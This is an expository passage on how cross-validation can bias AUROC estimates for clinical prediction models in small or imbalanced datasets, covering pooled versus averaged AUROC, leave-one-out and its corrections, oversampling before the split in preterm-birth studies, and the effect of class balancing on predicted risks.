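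One model scores all the test records in a fold, so an AUROC averaged across folds compares only scores from the same model. If that model's predictions are all a little too low, their order stays the same. A pooled AUROC also compares cases scored by one model with non-cases scored by another, so a general shift in either model's predictions can reverse their order. With ten folds of identical composition, nine out of ten pairs in a pooled AUROC compare scores from different models.

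Ordinary stratification doesn't always prevent the problem. Parker and colleagues give the example of 30 records, half of them cases, in ten folds of three. Three records cannot be half cases, so the best possible arrangement has five folds with two cases and five folds with one. The model that predicts the training share then gives these scores:

| Folds | Cases tested | Non-cases tested | Share of cases in training data |
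|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds with two cases each | 10 | 5 | 13/27, or 0.48 |
| Five folds with one case each | 5 | 10 | 14/27, or 0.52 |

Of the 225 pairs, 25 are in the right order, 100 are in the wrong order and 100 are tied. The pooled AUROC is (25 + 50)/225, or 0.33. Within each fold all the scores are equal, so the average AUROC across folds is 0.5, as it should be.

Pooling is still in use. *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), which documents software for medical imaging, describes an analysis that merges the predictions from ten test folds into one curve to mimic leave-one-out. It gives low bias as a reason, but the evidence suggests that pooling biases AUROC in small datasets.

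Leaving out one patient at a time has the same drawback if each patient has only one diagnosis, because the AUROC then compares patients scored by different models. The simulation of repeated measurements in newborns used this method with a ridge model as its benchmark. If the benchmark was too low, the simulation overstated the optimism of record-level splits. But the benchmark agreed closely with ten-fold cross-validation, so any such error was probably small.

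### Which models suffer most

A real model uses the patient's measurements as well as the share of cases. Parker and colleagues separate the two parts with Bayes' theorem, which can be written in terms of odds:

predicted odds = likelihood ratio × (training cases ÷ training non-cases)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the patient's measurements in a case divided by their probability in a non-case. In a dataset with *a* cases and *b* non-cases, the last term under leave-one-out is (*a* − 1)/*b* for a held-out case and *a*/(*b* − 1) for a held-out non-case. A case therefore outranks a non-case only if its likelihood ratio is more than *ab*/((*a* − 1)(*b* − 1)) times the non-case's.

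| Cases | Non-cases | Factor by which the case's likelihood ratio must be larger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 95 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.04 |

Adding non-cases to a dataset with five cases hardly lowers this hurdle, because the hurdle depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. With five cases, a dataset of 100 records can therefore be almost as vulnerable as one of 20. Many pairs change places if the measurements are only weakly related to the diagnosis, but few do if the measurements separate the groups well, because most likelihood ratios then differ by much more than the hurdle.

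Regularisation methods such as ridge regression make the bias worse because they shrink the model's coefficients, which pulls its predictions towards the average risk in the training data. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias* (Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with 20 invented patients, five of them randomly labelled as cases. The leave-one-out AUROC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression.

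They found the same pattern in a survey of 198 people, 29 of whom had diabetes. The models predicted diabetes from sex and waist-to-hip ratio. Leave-one-out gave an AUROC of 0.54 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.468, which is below chance, for ridge regression. Every other method they tried gave the models similar AUROCs. In their simulations, leave-one-out understated the AUROC of ridge regression by up to 0.274, and in that setting the error for ordinary logistic regression was about a quarter as large. Yet when the predictors were informative, ridge regression had the highest average AUROC on new patients, so a researcher who compared the models by leave-one-out could easily have rejected the best one.

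### Simulations and breast cancer data

Parker and colleagues simulated datasets of 30 records in which the measurements had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so the AUROC should have been 0.5. They used ten-fold cross-validation and a linear classifier that takes the share of cases into account. With unstratified folds, the pooled AUROC was below 0.5 at every share of cases from 10% to 90%, and it could fall below 0.3. It was lowest when the classes were unequal. Stratification removed much of the bias but not all of it. The averaged AUROC stayed at 0.5 throughout.

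They then trained support vector machines on random subsets of 98 patients from a breast cancer study. The study had measurements of 5,952 genes, and 52 of the patients developed distant metastases within five years. Pooled AUROCs were systematically too low with unstratified folds and with leave-one-out, and slightly low with stratified folds. Averaged AUROCs were similar with and without stratification.

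When Parker and colleagues shuffled the outcomes among the patients, a linear support vector machine gave a pooled AUROC only a little below 0.5 for samples of 50. A radial kernel, which in such data tends to predict the more common class for nearly everyone, gave a pooled AUROC more than one standard error (0.08) below 0.5. Parker and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake such a low value for a real signal. An AUROC of 0.23 looks like a good model with reversed scores, because reversing them would give 0.77, even though the data contain no information about the outcome.

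Shuffling the outcomes is also a way to check the folds, since the mean AUROC after many shuffles should be 0.5. If the mean is lower, a significance test has to compare the real result with the shuffled results rather than with 0.5.

### Benchmarks and published clinical models

Austin and colleagues tested leave-one-out on random data with 20 meaningless features and at least 250 records per dataset. Regularised logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23. Random forests, tested on 100 records at a time, and a nearest-neighbour method both had a mean of 0.48, because their predictions vary further from the average. The problem can therefore extend beyond very small datasets if the model is heavily regularised and the signal is weak.

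Their correction, rebalanced leave-one-out, also removes a random record of the opposite class to the held-out record from each training set. In the ten-record example, each model then trains on four cases and four non-cases. The correction works because every training set has the same share of cases. Despite its name, it does not even out the two classes; with 10 cases among 100 records, each training set has 9 cases among 98 records. With this correction, logistic regression on random data had an AUROC close to 0.5. Parker and colleagues had proposed the same method in 2007 under the name balanced leave-one-out.

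Austin and colleagues measured the bias in real data by cutting 49 public benchmark datasets to 50 records each. Regularised logistic regression had a median AUROC of 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with rebalancing. AUROCs that were already near 1 hardly changed. On several harder tasks, leave-one-out gave an AUROC of 0, whereas no rebalanced result was below 0.4.

The changes were much smaller when they repeated published clinical analyses.

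| Prediction | Model | Leave-one-out | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | Logistic regression | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Side effects of immunotherapy for melanoma | Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, from blood tests | Gradient boosting | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, from blood tests | XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.817 |

Austin and colleagues used 50 records in the benchmark to save computing time and because researchers typically use leave-one-out on small samples. On the harder benchmark tasks, the predictions probably stayed close to the average, which makes the bias larger. The clinical analyses used models whose AUROCs were already well above 0.5, so fewer pairs of predictions were close enough to swap order. None of the four changes would alter a doctor's view of the model, and the increases don't mean that rebalancing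 produced better models for patients. Austin and colleagues acknowledge that one could call such improvements technical, since the model's ability to predict has not changed.

They argue that the bias matters more when developers use leave-one-out to choose a model's settings. In the melanoma data, they tried 13 strengths of regularisation. Ordinary leave-one-out favoured weak regularisation (AUROC 0.817), while rebalanced leave-one-out favoured strong regularisation (0.845). At some of those strong settings, ordinary leave-one-out gave an AUROC of 0, so a developer using it would have ruled them out. In random data, nested cross-validation, in which developers choose the settings inside each training set, did not fix the problem when the outer loop was ordinary leave-one-out.

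### Scores on different scales

Pooling predictions across folds can lower the AUROC even when all training sets have nearly the same share of cases. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) showed this with four stratified folds on a task outside medicine, sorting news articles by topic. Only 38 articles, or 2.5%, belonged to the target topic.

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Averaged | Pooled |
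|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Each model ranked its own test articles well, but the models put their scores on different scales. A high score from one model was ordinary for another, so merging the lists mixed up the order. Pooling therefore also tests whether the models' scores are calibrated with one another. Researchers who report an AUROC usually don't intend to test this, but Forman and Scholz accept pooling for those who do.

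Parker and colleagues distinguish this from stratification bias because random differences between models pull a pooled AUROC towards 0.5, while uneven shares of cases across folds pull it towards 0.

When cases are rare, an unstratified fold may contain none and so have no AUROC to average. Forman and Scholz warn that some software then stops, while other programs silently skip the fold or count its AUROC as 0. They also found that WEKA, a widely used program, pooled predictions across folds in one part of its interface and averaged the folds' AUROCs in another. Two groups could therefore report different AUROCs for the same model and folds without knowing why. Forman and Scholz advised using the averaged AUROC.

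### Comparing the remedies

The last column gives the number of models that researchers would have to fit under each remedy to the survey of 198 people, of whom 29 had diabetes and 169 did not.

| Remedy | How it prevents the bias | Main cost | Models to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stratification | Every fold has the same share of cases | Often impossible | – |
| Averaged AUROC, five folds, repeated 40 times | Compares only scores from the same model | Smaller training sets; no single ROC curve | 200 |
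| Leave-pair-out | Holds out one case and one non-case together | Many models; no ROC curve | 4,901 |
| Rebalanced leave-one-out | Every training set has the same share of cases | One record fewer in training; still pools scores | 198 |

Exact stratification works only if the cases and the non-cases can both be divided evenly among the folds. No number of folds would do this for the diabetes survey, because 29 and 169 have no common divisor except 1. Austin and colleagues tested logistic regression on random data in folds of five records. The mean AUROC was 0.50 when 20% or 40% of the records were cases, because a fifth or two fifths of five is a whole number. When 10%, 30% or 50% were cases, all the AUROCs were below 0.45. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note in *Model validation in machine learning* that keeping each patient's records together makes an exact match harder still. Parker and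 colleagues therefore suggest stratifying as well as possible and then deleting at most one record of each class from each training set until the sets match.

**Averaging** the AUROC across folds is simple, but it uses few case/non-case pairs. With ten cases and ten non-cases in five stratified folds, each fold has four pairs, so a single round compares only 20 of the 100 possible pairs, and the result depends heavily on which records share a fold. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (Smith, Seaman and colleagues, 2014) measured this with a dataset of about 130 births, a fifth of them emergency caesareans. Across 50 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation on the same data, the averaged AUROC ranged from 0.594 to 0.773. When each result was itself the mean of 20 repetitions, the range narrowed to between 0.669 and 0.707. Repetition reduces the variation caused by the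 split, but not the uncertainty that comes from having so few patients.

In an eye-movement study, *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, Mozaffari and Nadi (2026) weight each fold's AUROC by its number of case-control pairs, so a fold without cases would have no weight in the average. They also divide the participants among the folds separately within each class.

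**Leave-pair-out** cross-validation holds out one case and one non-case, trains a model on the remaining records, and scores the pair. It repeats this for every possible pair, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the case scores higher, with ties counting half. Every training set has the same share of cases, and both scores in a pair come from the same model. In the ten-record example, the model that predicts the share of cases in its training set would give both records a score of 4/8 in each of the 25 rounds, for an AUROC of 0.5. Smith and colleagues tested the method on small samples from records of Down syndrome screening and of caesarean births. Its AUROC estimates were right on average in both, while those from leave-one-out were too low.

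Leave-pair-out cross-validation trains one model for every pairing of a case with a non-case, so 50 cases and 50 non-cases require 2,500 models, against 100 for leave-one-out. This is quick for logistic regression but may be too slow for a large neural network. The method also produces no overall ranking of the patients, so researchers cannot draw an ROC curve or read off the sensitivity at a chosen specificity. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, solve this by also comparing cases with cases and non-cases with non-cases, then ranking the patients by how many comparisons each one wins, as in a round-robin tournament. For the 198 people in the diabetes survey, this would take 19,503 models. The comparisons can be inconsistent, with patient A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.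 In simulations with a nearest-neighbour model, the tournament AUROC was also slightly too low.

**Rebalanced leave-one-out** needs no more models than ordinary leave-one-out, and it produces a ranking. Losing an extra record from each training set matters little in most datasets, but if there are only five cases, every model trains on only four of them. Because that record is chosen at random, the result also varies slightly from run to run. The method still pools predictions, so it doesn't fix the mismatch of scales that Forman and Scholz described. Parker and colleagues found that this mismatch made pooled AUROCs slightly low even with balanced training sets.

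Correcting the scores afterwards instead of changing the folds can inflate the AUROC. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) show this in the preprint of their paper for one such correction, subtracting each model's average prediction on its training data. They used a model that gives each record the label of its nearest neighbour, 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. If 10% of the records are cases and the data are random, a case and a non-case both score 0 about 81% of the time. Subtracting the training average always breaks these ties in favour of the case, because the average was lower when the case was held out. On random data with very unequal classes, the AUROC rose above 0.8.

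### Objections from statisticians

Some statisticians prefer the bootstrap to any form of cross-validation. It draws many samples of patients from the dataset, with repeats allowed, fits a model to each, and measures how much better each model does on its own sample than on the original data. Researchers subtract the average difference from the AUROC of the model fitted to all the data. Geroldinger and colleagues found that two versions of the bootstrap came closer to the true AUROC than cross-validation did in most of their simulations. They did not recommend the bootstrap, leave-pair-out or repeated five-fold cross-validation over the others, because the differences between the three were too small.

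However, Smith and colleagues found that the bootstrap can overstate the AUROC when there are five or fewer cases per predictor, especially if the true AUROC is low. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) reports simulations with many predictors in which a standard version of the bootstrap overstated the AUROC by 0.046 on average in one setting. Doubling the number of patients from 1,000 to 2,000 did not reduce the error, because the number of predictors doubled too.

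Another objection is that the problem is old and often unimportant. In *Recent paper*, a thread on the forum for the statistical software Stan, a user asked about the work of Austin and colleagues. Someone replied that statisticians had long known of the bias, and that it is small for measures that change smoothly with the predicted probability, such as the log score. A shift in that probability from 0.44 to 0.45 barely changes such a measure, but it can reverse the order of a pair. Simulations by Geroldinger and colleagues support this. Leave-one-out gave nearly unbiased estimates of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

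The objection does not justify using leave-one-out for AUROC, because the same reply accepts that the bias can be larger for that measure and that balancing may help, either by holding out two records at a time or by using the newer method. Geroldinger and colleagues go further and advise against using leave-one-out AUROCs to describe one model or to compare several. They note that leave-one-out was the only cross-validation for AUROC built into the standard logistic regression procedure of SAS, a widely used statistics package.

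## Predicting preterm birth: oversampling before the split

Uneven folds in a small dataset mostly lower the AUROC, but balancing the classes with copied or artificial cases (oversampling) before splitting the data raises it. A model that has learned nothing about the disease can then reach an AUROC above 0.9. Developers are also most tempted to make this mistake when they have few cases.

The best-documented example is the prediction of preterm birth (before 37 weeks of pregnancy) from the electrical activity of the uterus. Between 2013 and 2020, eleven studies reported good and often near-perfect results on one public database. A team that re-ran all eleven came close to those results only when it oversampled the data before splitting it.

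### The database and an early result

The Term-Preterm Electrohysterogram Database contains 300 recordings from 300 pregnancies, of which 38 ended preterm and 262 at term. A hospital in Ljubljana collected them between 1997 and 2006 from the general pregnant population. Each recording lasts about 30 minutes, uses four electrodes on the abdomen, and was made around week 23 or week 31 of pregnancy. Each woman has only one recording, so any split of the original data is by patient. A model that always predicts a term birth is right 87% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5.

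Fergus, Cheung and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning*, took one of the three signals in each recording and filtered out most of the interference from the mother's heartbeat and breathing. They reduced the signal to four numbers: its strength, peak frequency, median frequency and irregularity. They trained nine kinds of classifier on a random 80% of the records, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this 100 times. In later runs they balanced the data with SMOTE and added clinical information such as the mother's age, weight and previous births.

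| Data | Preterm records | Term records | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 38 | 262 | 0.61 |
| Signals, after SMOTE | 262 | 262 | 0.89 |
| Signals and clinical information, after SMOTE | 150 | 150 | 0.95 |
| Clinical information only | 38 | 262 | 0.55 |

The 0.95 became the paper's main result, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 90%. It is based on only 19 real preterm births, because the researchers had removed records with unreliable clinical information before applying SMOTE.

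Fergus and colleagues took the low AUROC in the last row as a sign that the signals were essential. But that run seems to have had no oversampling, although the text describes some. The paper's list of sample sizes gives 38 preterm and 262 term births for the run, and several classifiers had an error of 12.67%, which is the error from classifying every birth in the original data as term (38/300). The fall from 0.95 to 0.55 may therefore come from leaving out SMOTE rather than the signals.

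### Random oversampling and SMOTE

Random oversampling is the simplest way to balance a dataset. It draws cases from the smaller group at random, with replacement, and adds a copy of each until the two groups are the same size. For the preterm database, this takes 224 copies.

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, objected that copying makes a decision tree mark out small, very specific regions around the few cases it has. Their method creates new cases that lie between existing ones:

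1. Take a case and write its features as a list of numbers, *x*.
2. Find the five other cases whose features are closest to *x*.
3. Pick one of the five at random and call its features *z*.
4. Draw a random number *λ* between 0 and 1.
5. Add a new record with the features *x* + *λ*(*z* − *x*) and label it a case.

Suppose one preterm recording has a median frequency of 0.40 hertz and an irregularity score of 0.80, and the neighbour has 0.50 and 0.60. With *λ* = 0.3, the new record has a median frequency of 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.43 and an irregularity of 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.74. To balance the database, SMOTE must create about six such records for each real preterm recording. A common variant, ADASYN, creates more around preterm recordings that have many term recordings nearby.

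If developers oversample only the training data, the test data still consist of real patients in their original proportions. Problems arise when they oversample before splitting the data.

### How the leak works

Random oversampling turns 38 preterm records into 262, or about seven identical records for each birth. If the developers then split all the records at random into five folds, a preterm test record has no copy in the training data only if its six copies all land in the same fold as it does. The probability of that is (1/5)⁶, or 0.006%, rising to 0.03% for the few births with only six identical records. A preterm test record therefore has a copy in the training data more than 99.9% of the time. Random drawing copies some births more often than others, which lowers the average only to about 99.7%. In effect, oversampling has given each preterm birth several records, and the developers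 have then split by record, as in the wearable-sensor studies.

Oversampling before the split can produce a high AUROC even when the features are pure noise. For example, a simple model might give each test record the label of the most similar training record. Nearly all the preterm test records match their own copies in the training set, so sensitivity is close to 100%. Term records have no copies, so the nearest neighbour of each is one of about 210 term records or one of the 38 distinct preterm records, and the model wrongly labels about 15% of them preterm. Sensitivity of nearly 100% and specificity of 85% give an AUROC of about 0.92, although the model cannot predict anything about a new pregnancy.

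SMOTE makes no exact copies, but information still leaks in both directions between the test and training data.

- **From test to training.** On average, each real preterm record helps to create about 12 synthetic ones, six as the starting point and six as the neighbour. When the real record is in the test fold, nine or ten of these are usually in the training data. They all carry the label "preterm", and they lie on lines that end at the test record.
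- **From training to test.** About 85% of the "preterm" records in the test fold are synthetic. At least one of the two real records behind each of them is in the training data 96% of the time, and both are there 64% of the time. The model is mostly tested on blends of records that it has already seen.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, used 10,000 artificial records with five random features to test the effect of oversampling before the split. They labelled a random 10% as cases, so the features could not predict the labels. The AUROC was 0.49 without SMOTE, 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split, and 0.95 with SMOTE applied before it. Oversampling before the split can therefore inflate reported performance even in a large dataset.

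The leak also makes a common check unreliable. Developers often compare a model's performance on its training and test data, and take a small gap as a sign that it will work on new patients. *Cross-Validation for Imbalanced Datasets* (Santos, Soares and colleagues, 2018) measured this gap on 86 public datasets. Without oversampling, the AUROC was on average 0.069 higher on the training data than on the test data. Applying SMOTE inside the cross-validation gave a gap of 0.087, but applying it beforehand gave a gap of only 0.023, because the test records closely resembled the training records.

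### Re-running the preterm studies

By January 2020, Vandewiele and colleagues had found 24 machine-learning studies with clear prediction results on the preterm database. They sorted them by method:

- Eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting.
- Eight had tested only on a subset of the records, which avoided the imbalance that a clinic would face.
- Two had cut recordings into segments, with a risk that segments of one recording were in both training and test data.
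- Three seemed sound.

The three methodologically sound studies had much weaker results. In one, a new feature raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.60. Another had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 71%. The third had an accuracy of 89% on a group of recordings where always predicting a term birth would have scored 86%.

Vandewiele and colleagues then rebuilt the eleven suspect studies, programming more than fifty kinds of feature. Where a paper left out a detail, they filled it in as favourably as they could. They used ten-fold stratified cross-validation to test each method with oversampling before the split, with the same oversampling after it, and with no oversampling. The table shows the six studies that had reported an AUROC for recordings from both stages of pregnancy. The first row is the support vector machine of Fergus and colleagues.

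| Classifier and oversampling | Published | Re-run, before the split | Re-run, after the split | Re-run, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
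| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Moving the oversampling from before the split to after it lowered the AUROC by 0.36 to 0.49. A drop from a perfect score to chance would be 0.5, so the leak accounts for nearly all the predictive performance these studies had reported. Small differences between the original programs and the rebuilt ones could hardly explain a gap this large.

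Correct oversampling still seemed to help a little. Vandewiele and colleagues describe the gain in AUROC as roughly 3% to 10%. Across all eleven methods, the gain ranged from 0.016 to 0.112, with a median of 0.035. Adjusting the number of synthetic records and trying 19 oversampling algorithms raised AUROC somewhat more, but the best value was still only 0.65.

Even this modest benefit is uncertain. Seven of the eleven methods had an AUROC below 0.5 without oversampling, so part of the gain only raised them to chance level. With 38 preterm births, a difference of a few hundredths can also be luck. The recordings may hold some information about preterm birth, since the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.69, but the researchers had picked it from several thousand features.

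### The same mistake in medical imaging

The preterm studies all used the same small, very unbalanced dataset. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured the leak on 15 public datasets from radiomics, a field that turns medical images into tables of numerical features. The datasets, most of them about tumours, had between 51 and 922 records, and in each the larger class was at most four times the size of the smaller one.

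Demircioğlu ran five-fold cross-validation 30 times on each dataset, both with resampling inside the training folds and with resampling of all the data beforehand. In each run, Demircioğlu tried several classifiers and feature selection methods and kept the model with the highest AUROC. The inflation is the difference in AUROC between the best model with the mistake of resampling beforehand and the best model without it.

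| Methods applied before the split | Largest inflation of AUROC | Largest change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Random oversampling, SMOTE, two SMOTE variants, and SMOTE followed by removal of Tomek links | 0.343 | −0.184 |
| Random undersampling and removal of Tomek links | 0.042 | −0.043 |

A lower Brier score is better, so the leak made the predicted probabilities look more accurate too.

The inflation from oversampling grew with the imbalance, because a more unequal dataset needs more synthetic records to balance it. As a rule of thumb, the AUROC rose by about 0.10 each time the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one rose by 1, until the AUROC neared its maximum. Two versions of polynomial-fit SMOTE inflated the AUROC even in nearly balanced datasets, because they always create synthetic records.

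Undersampling before the split can distort the test by changing which patients are in it, although it creates no records and so cannot put copies of a test patient into the training data. A Tomek link, for example, is a case and a non-case that are each other's nearest neighbours, so they are hard to tell apart. Removing these pairs from the whole dataset takes difficult patients out of the test. The effect was small here, but Demircioğlu still advises against undersampling before the split.

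One published study showed both effects. It predicted which thyroid cancer patients had tumours in their lungs (212 of 9,738 did) and resampled all the data before training. The AUROC was 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Demircioğlu suggests that most of the difference is due to leakage.

Demircioğlu also compares the radiomics results with a bias of 3–10% in the preterm database, but this misreads Vandewiele and colleagues, who gave that range for the gain from correct oversampling. Leakage in that database produced a bias several times larger than 10%, as expected with a class ratio of almost seven to one.

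### Finding the mistake by arithmetic

Rebuilding eleven studies is slow, but oversampling before the split can also leave traces in the published scores because it changes the number of records in the test set. In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) presented a way to find these traces.

One of the eleven preterm studies reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of cases and non-cases. With the database's real numbers, it should be about

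(38 × 0.9139 + 262 × 0.9733) / 300 = 0.9658,

which is well above the reported figure. The study mentioned using oversampling to reach 244 preterm records, without making clear whether the test included them. With 244 in place of 38, the formula gives

(244 × 0.9139 + 262 × 0.9733) / 506 = 0.9447,

which matches to four decimal places.

This shortcut is only approximate when a study averages its scores over folds, because the folds may contain different shares of cases. The full test of Fazekas and Kovács allows for that. Under their basic conditions, 38 cases and 262 non-cases can be divided among five folds in 918 ways. For each one, a program searched for whole numbers of correct predictions that would produce all three averages, within rounding error, and found none. It did find a solution with 244 cases, so the scores are impossible for a correct cross-validation of the database but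 possible if the test data included synthetic records.

Kovács and Fazekas (2023) turned the method into free software, *mlscorecheck*. The user enters the scores, the number of decimal places, the numbers of cases and non-cases, and the type of test. For a single test set, the program searches for numbers of correctly classified cases and non-cases that fit every score. With 100 cases and 1,000 non-cases, for example, 81 correct cases and 850 correct non-cases give an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity of 0.81 and an F1 score of 0.4894. If the accuracy were 0.8474 and the other scores were unchanged, no combination would fit. The software has the preterm database built in, so a reader can check a paper about it with only the scores and the design of the cross-validation.

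The 2023 version could not test repeated random splits like those of Fergus and colleagues, but a reader can check their scores by hand. In the run with 262 preterm and 262 term records, all 18 reported sensitivities and specificities are multiples of 1/52. The highest sensitivity, for example, is 0.923, or 48/52. A fifth of 262 is about 52, so the test set seems to have had 52 "preterm" records, but the whole database has only 38. In the run behind the AUROC of 0.95, the scores are multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 "preterm" test records, but only 19 real preterm births were left.

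An impossible set of scores proves that something in the paper is wrong, but the cause may be a misprint or a different test design. Scores that pass may still come from a flawed study. The 2023 method works only with scores that depend on a cut-off, such as sensitivity, so it cannot check a paper that reports only an AUROC.

### How common the mistake still is

Demircioğlu searched for radiomics papers from 2023 that dealt with class imbalance and found 34. In five of them (15%), the description strongly suggested resampling before the split.

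Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate in a broader survey, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, which drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to a practical problem. Medicine was the largest field, with 37% of the sample. The researchers had AI systems read the papers under written rules and checked a selection of the results. Of the 110 applications with a full text, 46 had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, 41 reported resampling only the training data, and 23 did not report which they had done. After weighting for the number of papers published in each period, the researchers estimate that 37% of applications resample before splitting (95% confidence interval 26% to 48%).

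| Publication period | Resampled before the split | Stated that they resampled only training data | Full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | 11 | 10 | 29 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 22 | 10 | 42 |
| Since 2024 | 13 | 21 | 39 |

More of the recent papers describe the correct procedure, but there are too few to show that the mistake has become rarer. In 2018, Santos and colleagues noticed that it was most common among researchers who did not mainly study imbalanced data, and suspected that these researchers treated SMOTE as a routine data preparation step. Some recent papers present oversampling before the split as a legitimate option. *Monte Carlo Gradient Boosted Trees for Cancer Staging*, published in July 2025, offers SMOTE before the split as one of two strategies and lists leakage among its risks.

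Re-analyses from 2026 show that the leak can also change which model looks best. *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* compared three models that sort social media posts into six classes. In the flawed version of the comparison, the researchers cut the posts into chunks and oversampled them before the split, so both steps contributed to the leak.

| Model | F1, flawed order | F1, correct order |
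|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 |
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 |

XGBoost's large lead almost disappeared, much as the lead of the most flexible classifiers did in the hop trials.

The *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (January 2026) re-ran a study of heart disease with survey data from about 307,000 people. The original study had balanced all the data with SMOTE-ENN before splitting it, and reported that a nearest-neighbour model was clearly the best. SMOTE-ENN adds synthetic cases and then deletes records whose label disagrees with most of their nearest neighbours. A nearest-neighbour model gets those records wrong, so deleting them had probably removed many of its errors from the test. When the researchers re-ran the study and split the data first, every model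 scored much lower and the nearest-neighbour model lost its lead.

Researchers studying preterm birth have since recognised the problem, but high scores have continued to appear. Nieto Del-Amor, Prats-Boluda and colleagues (2022), in *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth*, criticise earlier studies for creating synthetic data before the split. They report an AUROC of 0.945 with a different strategy. They used a genetic algorithm to search many combinations of features, comparing them on validation data that they had balanced by dropping term births. Because the features were chosen from many candidates, the AUROC is a fair estimate only if it comes from women whose records were not used in the search.

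## Ovarian cancer diagnosis: balancing only the training data

If developers split the data first and balance only the training part, the model never trains on a copy or blend of a test patient, so the test AUROC is fair. But the model still learns from data in which half the patients are sick, so it predicts risks for a population like that. In a study of ovarian tumours, balancing hardly changed how well the models ranked the women, but it made them greatly overstate the risk of cancer.

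### How balancing shifts the predicted risks

Suppose a dataset has 50 cases and 950 non-cases, a prevalence of 5%. A certain test result occurs in 10 of the cases and 90 of the non-cases, so a patient with this result has a 10% risk. To balance the data by oversampling, a developer includes each case 19 times. The result then appears in 190 case records and 90 non-case records, so a model fitted to these data gives a risk of 190/280, or 68%. Undersampling instead keeps one non-case in 19, which leaves 10 cases and about 4.7 non-cases with the result, and the risk is again 68% (10/14.7).

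The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem in the form that Parker and colleagues used for small datasets, where the predicted odds are a likelihood ratio times the ratio of cases to non-cases in the training data. If *p* is the prevalence, then

original odds = likelihood ratio × *p*/(1 − *p*)

balanced odds = likelihood ratio × 1

Copying or dropping patients at random leaves the likelihood ratio alone, because it takes no account of their measurements. Therefore

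balanced odds = original odds × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

At a prevalence of 5%, balancing the training data multiplies the predicted odds by 19. A patient with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, which become 19/9, a predicted risk of 68%. The table shows the risk that a model trained on balanced data predicts for patients with four different true risks.

| True risk | Prevalence 20% (odds × 4) | Prevalence 5% (odds × 19) | Prevalence 1% (odds × 99) |
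|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% | 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 31% | 68% | 92% |
| 30% | 63% | 89% | 98% |

Balancing multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so the patients keep their order and the AUROC stays the same. However, a cut-off now corresponds to a different original risk. A predicted risk of 50% after balancing means odds of 1, which correspond to original odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). This is an original risk of *p*, the prevalence. A 50% cut-off after balancing therefore selects the same patients as a cut-off at the prevalence without balancing.

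Milder balancing causes a smaller shift. If the developer stops at four non-cases per case instead of one, the predicted odds rise by a factor of 19/4, and the patient with a 10% risk gets a prediction of 35%.

The rule is exact only for a model that recovers the true risks. Real models are trained on limited data, and SMOTE changes the cases' measurements as well as their number. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) derived the rule for random undersampling and oversampling, then tested it on simulated data and on patients from a large stroke trial. Logistic regression and tree-based models were very poorly calibrated after balancing, and balancing generally did not raise their AUROC.

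### Balanced models of ovarian tumours

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 658 of them (20%). A model that estimates the risk of malignancy before surgery can help doctors decide whether to operate and whether to refer the woman to a specialist cancer surgeon.

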